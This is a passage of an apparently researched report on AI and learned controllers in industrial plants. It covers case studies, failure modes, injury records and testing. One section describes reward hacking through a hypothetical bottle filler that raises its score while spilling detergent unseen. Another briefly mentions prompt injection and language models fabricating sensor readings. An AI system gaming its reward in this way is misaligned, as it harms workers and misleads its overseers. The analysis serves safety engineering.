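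Members of the production team told Yokogawa that they had no worries about the AI, because the plant had safety instrumentation and they could always switch back. But one of them recalled that operators phoned several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop it. They were nervous because the AI was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The run continued, and the team says that operators are now comfortable with the system. Still, the operators were free to stop the AI but phoned to ask first, so their authority may have been less clear in practice than on paper.

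After the test, the plant shut down for scheduled maintenance, and Yokogawa says that a new, more stable version of the model began operating in April 2022. Yet when the two companies announced the formal adoption of the system in March 2023, Yokogawa (2023) listed as a benefit that the same model could remain in use even after modifications during a routine shutdown. Both statements can be true, for example if the old model would still have worked but the engineers had a better one. The difference matters to anyone who hopes to use such a model for years without revising it, because only the 2023 account suggests that it can keep working after the plant changes.

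Over the following year, the outside temperature varied by about 40°C and the composition of the feedstock changed from day to day. The companies reported that control remained stable throughout and used 40 per cent less steam than manual control, with correspondingly lower carbon dioxide emissions. According to a footnote to the announcement, the comparison is with the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, so the figure does not describe the energy use of the whole plant.

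A saving that large over a full year of weather is unlikely to be an accident, but it is less clear how much of it comes from reinforcement learning. The team pointed out that FKDPP can operate two valves at once, which a person cannot do. A conventional controller that coordinated the valves might have captured part of the same gain. The plant had tried and failed to build one, so manual control was a fair baseline for its own decision. But a comparison with manual control cannot separate the benefit of reinforcement learning from the benefit of having any automatic controller.

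By 2026 the system had been in service for more than four years, through regular shutdowns, and Sakura reported no model-related problems. ENEOS was speaking as a customer at its supplier's conference, and Yokogawa sponsored the coverage. Even so, the length of service is better evidence than the percentages, because operators can switch the AI off at any moment and a plant has little reason to keep a controller that makes bad butadiene. The team told Yokogawa in its interview that the current model holds the level within 5 per cent of the target, and that the team wanted to reach about 2 per cent.

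### Running closer to the limit in a refinery

Big West Oil, which runs a refinery in Utah, let AI take over a tower called a debutaniser, which separates lighter products from petrol. The tower was too small for its job and ran almost constantly near its flood point, beyond which liquid no longer drains properly and the separation deteriorates. Operators stayed well below that point when they could, and results varied with the operator on duty. Legrande and McCloud (2025) describe the switch to AI control in *Plantwide AI optimisation and beyond*. Legrande works for the refinery and McCloud for Imubit, which supplied the AI.

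Imubit trained a neural network on the plant's operating history to imitate the process, then used it as a simulator in which a reinforcement learning controller practised hundreds of thousands of times. In service, the controller acts through the existing control system to adjust the heat supplied at the bottom of the tower and the temperature at which cooled liquid returns at the top. People set its constraints and targets, and operators can turn it off. Legrande and McCloud report a 2 per cent rise in the tower's throughput, and Imubit also reports a 0.6 per cent gain in the refinery's overall liquid yield.

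Because these gains are so small, the baseline matters more than it did at Yokkaichi. The gains are measured against earlier operating practice, and refineries change their feed often enough that a 2 per cent difference between two periods could have other causes. A convincing test would alternate between AI and operator control over matched weeks.

At the same refinery, AI also helped control the flash point of diesel (the temperature at which its vapour can ignite), which must stay above a legal or contractual minimum. The controller adjusted two temperatures that determine how well a tower strips out lighter material, and a model continuously estimated the flash point. As the estimates proved reliable, the operations team, not the AI, lowered the target towards the minimum, which cut the margin above it by about 4 to 5°F (2 to 3°C). In both cases the financial gain came from working with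 a thinner margin, which leaves less room for a wrong estimate.

Imubit has also published a case in which the benefit faded. Buenemann's *Closed-loop control on a refinery debutanizer, FCC riser and diesel stripper* describes an unnamed US refinery where operators used to change the temperature of a cracking reactor about once a week. The AI changed it continuously in small steps, within limits set by engineers, to favour whichever products were worth most. Yield rose, but then changes elsewhere in the refinery altered the feed, the gain slowed, and the team retrained the model on the new feed. Buenemann is Imubit's product marketing manager and gives no figures for the gain or the loss, but the account is unusually candid about drift in a working plant.

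Some companies get useful savings from AI that only advises operators. Evonik Oxeno, a German chemical producer, uses AI models at its Marl and Antwerp sites to find efficient operating points for separating 1-butene, another hard-to-separate hydrocarbon. It trained them on more than a million simulated scenarios. The recommendations appear on a dashboard, and the operator decides whether to follow them. Evonik reported in November 2026 that steam use per unit of product had fallen by about 6 per cent in the first applications. This figure can't be compared directly with the 40 per cent at Yokkaichi, because the two percentages refer to different quantities of steam. Nobody seems to have compared AI advice with direct AI control on the same column.

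### Chips, car bodies and motors

In discrete manufacturing, where a plant makes separate items instead of a continuous flow, AI has mostly received narrower jobs. At the Korean memory-chip maker SK hynix, for example, a model predicts the result of a process step from the machine's sensor readings, a technique called virtual metrology. Fabs physically measure only some of their wafers, so the predictions give a run-to-run controller more data for correcting the recipe. SK hynix has used a product called Panoptes VM in thin-film deposition since December 2022. By 2024 the company had made virtual measurements on more than 50 million wafers, according to EDACafe's *Gauss Labs and SK hynix Publish the Latest Results* (2024).

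The process control uses the model's predictions to adjust production, and the model learns online, at very high volume, as the condition of the process changes. The model does not choose the settings, but if the controller relies on its predictions, a lasting error in them would cause a lasting error in the layer.

SK hynix reported an average reduction in process variability of 21.5 per cent, while Silicon Semiconductor's *Gauss Labs releases AI based Virtual Metrology solution Panoptes VM 2.0* gives a figure of about 29 per cent. Outsiders would need to know the original spread, in nanometres, to judge either figure. SK hynix has invested in the supplier, Gauss Labs, so customer and vendor share an interest in the result.

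Magna's car plant in Graz, Austria, lets software decide when to take equipment off the line. The plant builds several car models on one line by clamping each underbody to a carrier that holds it in position through every welding station. A worn carrier distorts every body it holds, and staff can't measure its locating pins during production. The plant used to take every carrier out for inspection about twice a year.

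*Validation and Generalization of Key Building Blocks for Cyber-Physical Systems in Manufacturing* (Gfoellner, Kribernegg and colleagues, 2026) describes how the new system detects problems with carriers from measurements of the underbodies they hold. Robots with optical sensors already take these measurements. Once a day, a program compares bodies that shared a carrier, looks for shifts that recur with that carrier, and estimates the probability that the carrier deviates by more than 0.2 millimetres. If the probability exceeds a set limit, the software selects the carrier for ejection, and either an operator or the line's PLC removes it. People set the tolerance, the probability limit and the rest of the process, and the system does not change them. The method is statistical anomaly detection rather than a learned control policy, but it changes which equipment is in use without anyone programming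 the change.

From January 2023 to March 2024, the plant ejected 25 per cent fewer carriers on one platform and 51 per cent fewer on another than a fixed 180-day interval would have required. The second platform had 110 ejections. Eleven were suspect carriers removed early, after 62 days on average, and the other 99 had been in use for an average of 405 days.

The baseline is calculated, since no parallel line kept to the old schedule, and it looks slightly too high. The percentages imply about 2.7 scheduled inspections per carrier, but 15 months contain only about 2.5 intervals of 180 days. Using 2.5, the reductions come to roughly 20 and 48 per cent, still a substantial saving. The engineers checked the algorithm by measuring ejected carriers, and they report that it cuts the time to detect a bad one from months to hours or days. Magna treats the product-quality and cost data as confidential,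 so the published results don't show whether car bodies improved. Gfoellner and Kribernegg both work for Magna and are inventors on the related patents.

A more ambitious system from the same plant would come closer to reconfiguration. Robots would rebuild carriers for different car models from a store of interchangeable plates, and an algorithm would choose the plates whose small errors best cancel out. In 150 trial changeovers, robots and software took a few minutes to do work that takes people up to seven and a half hours. The system has finished prototype testing, but no customer has ordered it yet, so it has not been used in production.

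Neuromeka, a Korean robot maker, has gone furthest in using learned control to handle the product. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-armed robot on the company's own electric-motor line that inserts three cables into each motor and solders them. A skilled worker normally does this, because the cables bend and the holes leave less than a millimetre of clearance. Neural networks guide the grasping, insertion and soldering. A fixed program sets the order of the steps, and the robot repeats pre-taught movements wherever the work is predictable. Engineers trained each network on less than 20 minutes of real-world data.

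In one run of 5 hours and 10 minutes, the robot made 108 motors. It took 159 seconds per motor without interruptions, compared with 141 for experienced workers, and pauses for people and materials raised its average to about 172. The headline success rate of 99.4 per cent is for insertion-and-soldering operations, of which 322 out of 324 succeeded. If the two failures were on different motors, about 98 per cent of motors needed no repair. An operator found both faults in routine checks and fixed each in about 47 seconds.

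The engineers project that freeing the worker for other tasks would raise throughput by 81 to 99 per cent at this production stage and by about 5 per cent across the whole process. No one has yet run the line long enough to confirm this. All five team members work for Neuromeka.

The robot had no fence. A neural network monitored the surrounding space with a laser scanner and slowed or stopped the arms when someone came close. Neuromeka's engineers call this monitor a research prototype and have not had it certified as a safety system. Unlike the protection around the AI at Yokkaichi, this robot's protection depended partly on a learned model. Five hours without an injury is very little evidence that such a monitor is good enough.

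Scheduling is another candidate for learned control. *Logic-informed reinforcement learning for cross-domain optimization of large-scale cyber-physical systems* (2025) reports a trial in a factory making door headers for lifts. The software assigned workpieces to two parallel lines and ordered the robots' operations. It had learned only from past records and did not experiment during the trial. Researchers compared it with the plant's existing rule-based dispatcher, a better baseline than no automation. But the order consisted of five workpieces, too few to tell whether the software was a better scheduler or the order happened to suit it.

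### When the simulator was too kind

In *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026) describe a test that went badly, in which an AI controlled the heating network of the Technical University of Darmstadt's research factory. The network has a gas boiler, two units that generate both heat and electricity, and a heat store that can shift production to hours when electricity prices are favourable. Every three minutes the AI chose which of these to run and at which of a few preset levels. Local controllers still handled the pumps and valves, and the original rule-based controller took over whenever the temperature in a buffer tank left its permitted range. The team also required the generating units to run for at least three hours at a time.

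The table compares the AI with the rule-based controller, over 90 days in simulation and three days on the real network.

| Measure | Rules, simulated | AI, simulated | Rules, real | AI, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall from target temperature (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (%) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| Running time of generating units, as a measure of wear (hours, longer is better) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
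| CO₂ emissions (g per kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |

In simulation, the AI cut costs by 18 per cent. On the real equipment, it cost about 4 per cent more than the rules and let the temperature fall three times as far below target as they did. It kept switching the heat store between charging and discharging, never started the second generating unit, and did not exploit changing electricity prices. This happened even though the team had calibrated the simulator with real measurements, and its gas and electricity totals over two days were within 5 and 6 per cent of the measured ones.

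Three days is a short test, and the starting temperatures differed between the real runs, so the small cost difference might not hold up in a longer one. The temperature shortfall is harder to dismiss. The controller did run stably, and fallback rules were in place to limit harm. The choice of baseline also matters. The AI did worse on four of five measures than a competent set of rules written by engineers who knew the network, but it might have looked like a success compared with manual control or no control.

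### The cases that nobody writes up

Darmstadt could publish its result because its factory exists for research. A company whose controller disappoints has little reason to announce it, and its supplier has even less. This can greatly distort the published record. Suppose twenty refineries install a controller that does nothing useful, while ordinary changes in feed and weather move throughput by a per cent or two from year to year. About half will see an improvement, and a few will see one of around 2 per cent. If only those few publish, the literature will show consistent, modest gains from a product that does not work. Selective publication is a serious problem for the smaller claims, though it can't explain a 40 per cent cut in steam or four years of service.

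Most projects reported as failures ended before the AI controlled anything. Gfoellner and colleagues mention two at Magna that are on hold. One was meant to detect badly tightened screws that had passed the usual checks. The algorithm was complete, but the tightening system could not export its data automatically, and exporting by hand was impractical. The other was meant to simplify the testing of paint dryers, but it stalled because the quality records lacked the time stamps needed to match them with temperature data. These projects provide little evidence about whether AI controls a process well. They suggest that old data systems may stop more projects than bad algorithms do, although two projects from one plant are weak evidence for a general rule.

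Operators are another obstacle. *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control* (2026) describes a system that retrains control policies, compares several versions and releases the best one. The system has been used in production since 2023. When the selection did not include a score for operator trust, operators rejected 23 per cent of the policies that had passed the accuracy tests. The remedy was to include that score. This may filter out policies that experienced people rightly distrust, but it may also favour familiar-looking policies over better ones.

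The same developers report that process capability, a measure of how comfortably output fits within its tolerances, improved by 28 to 45 per cent over "uncontrolled baselines", which almost any working controller should beat. They also report no safety incidents attributed to machine learning, with five layers of safeguards in place. That is encouraging, but the count depends on who decides what caused an incident.

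### How many plants do this?

No survey gives a precise count of plants that let AI control production. In Deloitte's *AI in manufacturing*, which comes closest, 18 per cent of participants reported using "Physical AI / closed-loop systems", compared with 42 per cent for machine learning in general and 40 per cent for generative and agentic AI. The category mixes robots with process control, so the share with a closed loop like the one at Yokkaichi is probably smaller. The survey also counts companies rather than plants, so a firm with one automated tower and fifty manual ones would count as a user.

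Vendors count applications, and one refinery can have several. Legrande and McCloud put the number of refining applications of closed-loop AI like Imubit's at more than 90, but that figure does not show how many are switched on today. Operators can turn a controller off, so the useful number would be the share of hours it runs, which suppliers could easily collect.

Grant Thornton's *Manufacturing insights* (2026) found that 48 per cent of manufacturers were still only piloting AI of any kind, compared with 34 per cent across all industries. Only 7 per cent of manufacturers had a tested plan for responding to an AI incident, and 12 per cent were confident of passing an independent audit of how they govern AI. These answers cover office software as well as machines, so they cannot show how well prepared the few plants with closed-loop control are.

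## What new ways of failing does self-adaptation bring?

The learned controller in the Darmstadt heating network let the temperature fall too low, although the pumps ran, the valves moved on command, and the software computed what it had been trained to compute. A technician looking for the fault would have found no broken part to replace.

Engineers usually describe how a system fails as a chain from fault to error to failure. *Risk and Reliability Evaluation of Future Industrial Automation Systems*, a review of 92 papers by Morozov, Fabarisov and colleagues, sets out this chain. A fault is a defect, which may lie dormant for years. Once activated, it causes an error, an incorrect state inside the system. If the error spreads far enough, the system fails, meaning that it behaves contrary to its specification. The chain describes a broken wire very well but suits a learned controller less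 well, because the trouble may not start with a defect in any part, and there may be no specification to compare the behaviour with.

### Old faults that adaptation hides

The detergent cell can fail in ordinary ways. The valve seal may wear, a wire may work loose from the flow meter, or the program may not reset a counter after an emergency stop, so that the first bottle after every restart overflows. Although wear occurs at random and the program error is systematic, each of these faults has a specific location, and repairing it returns the cell to the condition that engineers approved. The program error is also easier to find because it recurs whenever the same conditions do.

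Self-adaptive plants still have all of these faults. In their review, Morozov and colleagues list faults ranging from vibration and frozen sensors to network delays and flipped bits in memory, as well as flaws in the data behind AI components. They consider combinations of faults harder to assess than single ones, and even a simple tuner can produce a bad combination.

As the valve wears, it closes more slowly and lets more detergent through after the closing command. The tuner compensates by lowering the cut-off from 492 millilitres to 491, then 490, so every bottle is still filled correctly. After some months the cut-off reaches 485, the lowest value the engineer allowed, and the bottles start to overfill. By then the tuner has compensated for seven millilitres' worth of wear, while the operator's screen has shown a steady fill volume. Without the tuner, rising fill volumes would have warned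 somebody early on.

A faulty scale is worse. If the scale that checks the bottles starts to read one millilitre low, the tuner adds a millilitre to each bottle, and the screen shows exactly 500 millilitres while every bottle is overfilled. In both cases the fault no longer shows in the displayed fill volume, but it can still be found in the cut-off or by an independent check of the scale. A plant that installs a tuner therefore has to watch the tuner's corrections as well as its results.

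### Drift after a change of material or tool

Machine shops can judge the wear of a cutting tool from the current its motor draws, because a blunt edge needs more force. Suppose a frozen model has learned that a fresh tool draws 10 amperes and that each tenth of a millimetre of wear adds one more. The shop replaces tools at 0.3 millimetres of wear, or 13 amperes. Then the purchasing department switches to a coated tool that cuts more easily, so it draws only 9 amperes when fresh. The new tool reaches 13 amperes at 0.4 millimetres of wear, which is past the limit, and some tools break before then.

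The model is the same one that engineers tested, but the stock of tools has changed, and the person who ordered the new tools may not have known that a model depended on the old ones. CISA lists altered production processes as a cause of drift, and the feed changes that slowed the gain at Imubit's unnamed refinery were an example.

Passing failing equipment as healthy is a more serious error than flagging healthy equipment as failing. A coating that drew more current would have led to early replacements and false alarms, which cost money and tire the operators but rarely break anything. CISA gives a fictional example of a model that predicts failures of an industrial generator, and names only the risk that the plant replaces equipment too early. A business case that leaves out the risk of missed failures will look better than it should.

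Averages can hide drift for a long time. Old stock runs down slowly, so at first perhaps one tool in ten is of the new type. The average error in the estimated wear is then only 0.01 millimetres, which is easy to miss, although every tool of the new type already wears 0.1 millimetres past its limit. An engineer who plotted the error separately for each type of tool would spot the problem at once, but only if the shop still measures its worn tools.

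A model that keeps learning could adjust to the new coating within a few shifts, which is why SK hynix lets its metrology model learn online. Online learning corrects this kind of drift by making the model depend on whatever data it learns from next.

### Learning the wrong thing

A reinforcement learning program learns to maximise the number that engineers give it, and anything they leave out of that number does not affect what it learns. Suppose the filler earns one point for each good bottle, so speeding up from 30 to 36 bottles a minute earns it six more points a minute. At the higher speed, 2 millilitres splash out of each bottle, and the filler adds 2 millilitres to replace them, so every bottle still passes the weight check. Over an eight-hour shift, about 35 litres of detergent spill onto the floor beside the door operators use to go in and clear jams, and no sensor detects the spill.

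Somebody would notice that puddle within hours, but extra wear takes longer to spot. In simulation, the Darmstadt controller cut operating costs but also ran the generating units in much shorter stretches, a sign of heavier wear. A reward based only on fuel and electricity costs would have reflected the savings but not the wear.

Reward hacking occurs when a learner scores well in a way its designers did not intend. Lindhout and Reniers list it among the security problems of cyber-physical systems, next to hackers and damaged data. That classification is odd, since nobody has broken in. Reward hacking is closer to a mistake in the specification, but the reward is often the only precise statement of what the controller should do, and by that standard the filler that floods the floor has not failed.

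Another kind of error comes from models that learn from the results of their own decisions. A foundry makes 1,000 castings a day, of which 20 have cracks. An inspection model picks 30 castings for X-ray, and 15 of them turn out to be cracked. The other five cracked castings go out to customers. Every night the foundry retrains the model and counts every casting that skipped the X-ray as sound, so the five cracked castings it missed are labeled as sound in the training data.

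After a few weeks, the model might pick only 15 castings a day to X-ray, of which 12 are cracked. The foundry still makes 20 cracked castings a day, so it now ships eight of them. The recorded figures look better, though, because the share of X-rays that find a crack has risen from 50 to 80 per cent and the number of known defects has fallen from 15 a day to 12. X-raying another 50 castings a day at random would find about two of the missed cracks in a five-day week, which is enough to give people reason to question the figures.

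Good control can similarly deprive a model of data. A column that always stays near its target produces no recent records of how it behaves far from the target. A model that learns only from recent data gradually loses the knowledge it would need if something pushed the column away.

A system that learns in a simulator tends to settle where the simulator is most wrong in its favour. Suppose ten settings cost exactly the same on the real plant, and the simulator's estimates of those costs have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 3 per cent. The setting that looks cheapest is the one with the most favourable error. On average it will appear to save 4.6 per cent, but the plant will save nothing. With 625 settings, the number that four valves with five moves each allow, the false saving grows to about 9 per cent.

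This may partly explain what happened at Darmstadt, where the simulator's energy totals were close to the measured ones but the expected saving did not appear. A simulator that is accurate on average may still be inaccurate at the particular settings a learner chooses. A person choosing between two or three sensible options faces much less of this risk.

### Two correct controllers and a wrong result

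The failures described so far come from an error in one model. Two controllers can also produce a bad result together when each is correct.

On a line that makes pump housings, one station positions the housing in a clamp and the next positions a drill. A gauge at the end of the line measures how far the hole is from its proper place. Either station can correct the error by shifting its own position, and the two shifts add up. Call the measured error *e*, and let each station correct a share *g* of it before the next part arrives. A station working alone leaves

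(1 − g)e

and the two together leave

(1 − 2g)e

With g = 1, either station alone removes an error of 0.10 millimetres at once. If both are active, each shifts by 0.10 millimetres, so the total correction is 0.20 and the next hole is off by 0.10 in the opposite direction. Both stations then correct back, and the error alternates between +0.10 and −0.10 for as long as the line runs.

By the same calculation, three stations leave an error of (1 − 3g)e. The table shows the number that multiplies the error with each new part.

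| Share corrected by each station (g) | One station | Two stations | Three stations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.4 | −1.1 |
| 1.0 | 0 | −1 | −2 |

The error dies away between −1 and 1, swings forever at −1, and grows below −1. The row for 0.7 is the dangerous one because one station works well and two work nearly as well, so nobody has a reason to worry when the plant adds a third. The error then goes from 0.10 to −0.11 to 0.12, and reaches 0.26 millimetres after ten parts. Yet an engineer who tests the new station by itself will find nothing wrong with it. In the row for 0.3, each extra station makes the line settle faster, so overlapping controllers do not always do harm.

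Some of the usual methods for finding hazards are better suited to this one than others. According to Morozov and colleagues, the most commonly used qualitative method is still failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers go through the components and ask how each could fail. That question doesn't lead them to this hazard, because no component fails. In system-theoretic process analysis, engineers start from the control structure and ask which control actions would be hazardous. This gives them a reason to consider what happens when both stations act on the same reading, but they can't find the problem if their diagram doesn't include both stations.

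Learning might even help. If each station estimates its own effect from live data, it finds that a shift of 0.10 changed the error by 0.20 and halves its corrections. With g = 0.5, the pair then removes each error in one step. But each station's estimate now depends on the other station's behavior. When the drill station is shut down for maintenance, the clamp station removes only half of each error until it learns to make full corrections again. The drill station then returns with its old value of 0.5, the shares add up to 1.5, and the next correction overshoots by half the error. That swing dies out by itself, but with more stations, longer delays and different rates of learning, it is much harder to predict whether a swing will die out.

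Limiting how far each station can shift would cap the size of the swing but might not end it. CISA warns more generally that tighter coupling between automated actions raises the risk of cascading failure. On this line, a third machine that tunes itself to the position of the hole would also follow the swing.

### A layout that nobody assessed

ISO 13854, the international standard on crushing hazards, sets a minimum gap of 500 millimetres wherever a moving part could trap a person's body against something fixed. Suppose the table that carries pallets of detergent stops 520 millimetres from the labelling unit. Planning software then replaces the unit with one that can label spray bottles but is 80 millimetres deeper, which shrinks the gap to 440 millimetres. Both machines are still safe according to their own documents, and the planner's solution is valid because the capability descriptions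 list heights, torques and speeds but not where a person might stand.

The hazard comes from combining the two machines, so inspecting either one alone would miss it. It also appears only in some layouts, which makes it harder to catch with a procedure that Morozov and colleagues describe as a one-off, mostly manual exercise before a machine starts work. That approach made sense when software updates were rare.

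Repeating this exercise for every possible layout soon becomes impractical. Six modules can be arranged in 720 different orders. At two days each, an engineer would need more than six years of working days to cover them all. Most of those orders make no sense, such as capping a bottle before filling it, but even fifty sensible ones would take 100 days. This workload strengthens the case for Bitsch and Senjic's idea of restricting the software to configurations that designers have judged feasible.

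### When somebody interferes on purpose

An intruder can cause many of these failures by altering the data a model learns from, the model itself, or the instructions it receives. One way to alter a language model's instructions is prompt injection, in which someone plants text in a document and the model treats it as a command. A language model can also fail without an intruder, by fabricating a plausible sensor reading. CISA says such models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

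Learning changes how long false data do damage. They affect a conventional control loop only while they continue. A run-to-run controller carries a false measurement forward, but the measurement's influence fades at a known rate. When a neural network has trained on false data, their influence doesn't fade at a known rate. To restore the network, engineers have to know when the tampering began, and reloading an earlier version discards whatever the network has properly learned since.

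Adaptation also tends to give intruders more ways in. Some industrial devices now have built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work, and CISA warns that vendors may not make clear which outside connections their products open. Plants also gather their process data in one place to train models, and an attacker who steals this data can plan an attack with more precise physical effects. CISA advises pushing data out of the plant network to the AI, so that the AI needs no standing access to the network. This works for a model that only gives advice, but a controller that moves valves needs a way to send commands back into the network.

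The best-known attack on industrial safety controls involved no AI. In 2017, intruders reached the safety instrumented system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, the separate layer that shuts the process down when it becomes dangerous. The security company FireEye, which published the first account that December, reported that they had gained remote access to an engineering workstation and used it to try to reprogram the safety controllers. Some of the controllers detected that the code in their redundant processors no longer matched and went into a safe state, which stopped the plant. The US Justice Department later charged an employee of a Russian research institute and said that the attack had caused two emergency shutdowns.

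The security failure thus became a production failure, but the controllers' checks on their own code kept it from becoming a safety failure. If the new code had loaded cleanly, the plant could have run without working protection, and nobody would have known until it needed that protection.

This matters for learned control because the argument for allowing it usually relies on the safety layer beneath it, as it did at Yokkaichi. That argument holds as long as the barriers are independent. If the network connection that an AI needs also gives an intruder a route to the safety controllers, one break-in can disable both layers. Lindhout and Reniers conclude that safety management and security management are becoming entangled. In a plant of this kind, the machine's risk assessment should include a network diagram.

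### What the accident records can show

Most published records of robot injuries cover robots in general and contain almost nothing about how the robots chose their movements.

A Korean news report by 설 (2026), *작업자 남았는데 로봇 재가동…40대 노동자 사망*, describes a death in September 2026 at a factory belonging to an affiliate of the food company Ottogi. Staff were testing robotic equipment that loads pallets. When a problem occurred, they stopped the equipment, fixed it, and told everyone to leave. A contractor's employee in his forties was still inside, tidying the products on a pallet, when the equipment restarted and crushed him. He died four days later, and the police and the labour ministry began investigating. The report doesn't mention AI, and restarting equipment while someone is still inside is one of the oldest hazards of automation.

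A death in the United States in March 2018 followed a similar course. The Machine Record's summary, *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*, describes a 63-year-old employee who went into a robot cell to adjust a sensor, asked the operator to restart the robots, and watched them complete two cycles. During the third, the employee stepped into one robot's area, and the robot came down and struck a fatal blow. The robots appear to have behaved as usual. A person would learn even less from watching two cycles of a robot whose program changes itself, though nothing in the summary suggests that this robot's program did.

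To see wider patterns, investigators depend on collections of short reports. AIHA's *OSHA Releases Severe Occupational Injury Report Statistics for 2024* (2026) notes that OSHA, the US workplace regulator, received 9,034 reports of severe injuries in 2024. OSHA's rules cover only about half of American workers. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) covers the same kind of reports for 2015 to 2022 and identifies 77 robot accidents, about ten a year. Stationary robots accounted for 54 of them, which mostly caused finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. If the yearly total of reports was similar in those years, robots were involved in roughly one in a thousand reported severe injuries. In Korea, *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 accidents between 2009 and 2019 in which robots injured operators, all but 14 in manufacturing.

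The largest set of claims, 1,076, comes from *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026). About a fifth are strains from lifting, pushing or repetitive work around the robot, and in 202 cases the robot had no power. Falls, slips and trips made up 11 per cent of the claims but 30 per cent of the cost, so the filler's wet floor should be taken seriously.

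The study also classes three-quarters of the claims as collaborative, but the label seems to describe the job more than the design of the robot, since Suresh and colleagues' examples of collaborative applications include assembly, welding and material handling. The figure is therefore probably not evidence about the new generation of robots that work beside people without a fence. In manufacturing, yearly claims fell from 68 in 2001, when robots designed to share a workspace were barely on the market, to 23 in 2020.

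Data like these could hardly reveal an injury in which learning or reconfiguration played a part. Each claim comes with a description of only one to three sentences. In 55 per cent of the claims the researchers could not tell whether the robot stood in a cage, and in 33 per cent they could not tell whether it was switched on. Someone standing beside the machine could have seen both, but not whether its control policy had changed overnight. The study also has no category for control software.

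Searching by keyword leaves another gap in the injury data. Robot injuries have no standard classification code, according to a statement from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) quoted by Claims Journal (2019), so researchers search injury descriptions for particular words. Suresh and colleagues used terms such as "robot", "automated guide" and "machine vision", but none for AI or learning. Their data would miss a worker scalded at a valve run by a learned controller unless the description happened to contain one of those terms.

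The claims data also leave out many of the firms most likely to have tried learned control, because very large employers in Ohio tend to insure themselves. The data end in 2020, two years before the AI at Yokkaichi began controlling its valves.

None of these sources identifies an injury caused by learning or reconfiguration, but this is weak evidence of safety because the records are thin. Databases of AI incidents depend heavily on press coverage, and early news stories about an accident rarely cover the control software. The number of such injuries is probably small, if only because few plants let AI control production and most of those keep conventional interlocks. This estimate is based on the number of plants, not on accident data.

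In *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety*, NIOSH argues that a standard classification of robot injuries would help to find and monitor cases. Suresh and colleagues suggest that reports could include the robot's model number. That would help with conventional robots, since two machines of the same model running the same program behave alike. Two self-adaptive machines of the same model may behave differently, so an investigator would need the version of the policy that was running, the date of its last update, the layout of the line at the time, and a log of the software's commands in the minutes before the injury.

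## How can a learning controller be tested before it runs a machine, and after each update?

After an injury, an investigator who knew which version of a policy was running would next ask how the plant had tested it. For an ordinary PLC program, the answer is a list that pairs each requirement with a test, such as opening the door while the capping head turns and timing how long the head takes to stop. An engineer can also read the program and find the instruction that stops the head.

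Neither method works well on a neural network. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from two international standards bodies, discusses why. India adopted it unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

### Why a list of requirements is not enough

In machine learning, the training data largely take the place of a written specification. Suppose the detergent plant underfills bottles on cold mornings, so its engineers add 500 recordings of cold, thick detergent and retrain the controller. The new version fills those bottles correctly but now closes the valve too late on foamy detergent. In a conventional program, engineers usually keep protective measures separate so they can test each one alone. According to TR 5469, they can't do this with a trained network, because data added to deal with one risk can affect how the network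 handles the others.

Testers of conventional software also measure coverage, the share of a program's instructions and branches that the tests have run. A typical neural network does the same multiplications and additions for every input, so a test that fills one bottle runs all of its code. The important measure is how many of the possible inputs the tests cover. Nine sensors with ten possible readings each give a billion combinations, which would take about 32 years to test at one per second.

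Controller designs often lack explicit limits that an engineer could check. Yusuf and Gaaloul (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Architectural Shift from Traditional to AI-Enabled Simulink Controllers*, examined 62 controller models, half traditional and half AI-based. Blocks from the group that includes caps on a signal or its rate of change appeared in 10 of the 31 traditional controllers and 4 of the 31 AI controllers. Designers of learned controllers tend to put limits into the training, for example as a penalty in the reward. A penalty makes the controller less likely to exceed the limit but doesn't prevent it, and a reviewer cannot point to the place where the limit applies.

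The gap is partly due to the sample. Twenty-three of the AI controllers used reinforcement learning, and all of these shared one basic template without such blocks. Six traditional controllers also lacked them because they used model predictive control, which can handle limits inside its own calculation. Still, the 13 practitioners in the study rated these blocks as slightly more essential in AI controllers than in traditional ones. Only five of them recognised from its diagram that a steam condenser's controller was a neural network.

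TR 5469 recommends building the tests from the list of hazards. For each hazard, engineers check that the test data include the situations that cause it, cover reasonable variations of them, and are numerous and diverse enough. They also check that small changes in the input don't make the result wrong. Each test needs a known right answer, which is difficult to establish when a controller has learned by trial and error. Engineers can compare its commands with those of a well-tested conventional controller. A second network trained on the same data is a poor substitute, because it probably has the same gaps.

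### Simulators, with and without the real hardware

Simulation allows far more tests than a real machine does. In a software-in-the-loop test, the finished code runs on an ordinary computer against a simulated plant. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the code runs on the actual PLC, which is wired to a simulator instead of the machine.

The second kind of test can find problems that the first misses. Suppose the filling network computes the same commands in both tests, but takes 2 milliseconds on an engineer's workstation and 30 on the PLC. If detergent flows at 250 millilitres a second, the extra 28 milliseconds add 7 millilitres to every bottle.

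A simulator also lets engineers freeze a sensor or cut off the cooling without endangering anyone, but they have to test the simulator before they rely on its results. TR 5469 lists four properties to check: whether the simulator suits the purpose, can reveal the faults in question, computes its equations correctly, and matches the real equipment. The 542 deliberately faulty programs behind PLCWorld tested the second property.

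The simulator's match with real equipment is the hardest to establish, as the Darmstadt test showed, because engineers may not know which conditions a controller will create until they have trained it. They can then take new measurements in those conditions and correct the simulator before continuing.

### Searching for a failure

Engineers can use a program to search for inputs that make a simulated system break a stated requirement, a method called falsification. The requirement has to be written so that the program can calculate the margin by which the system met it and tell a near miss from a comfortable pass.

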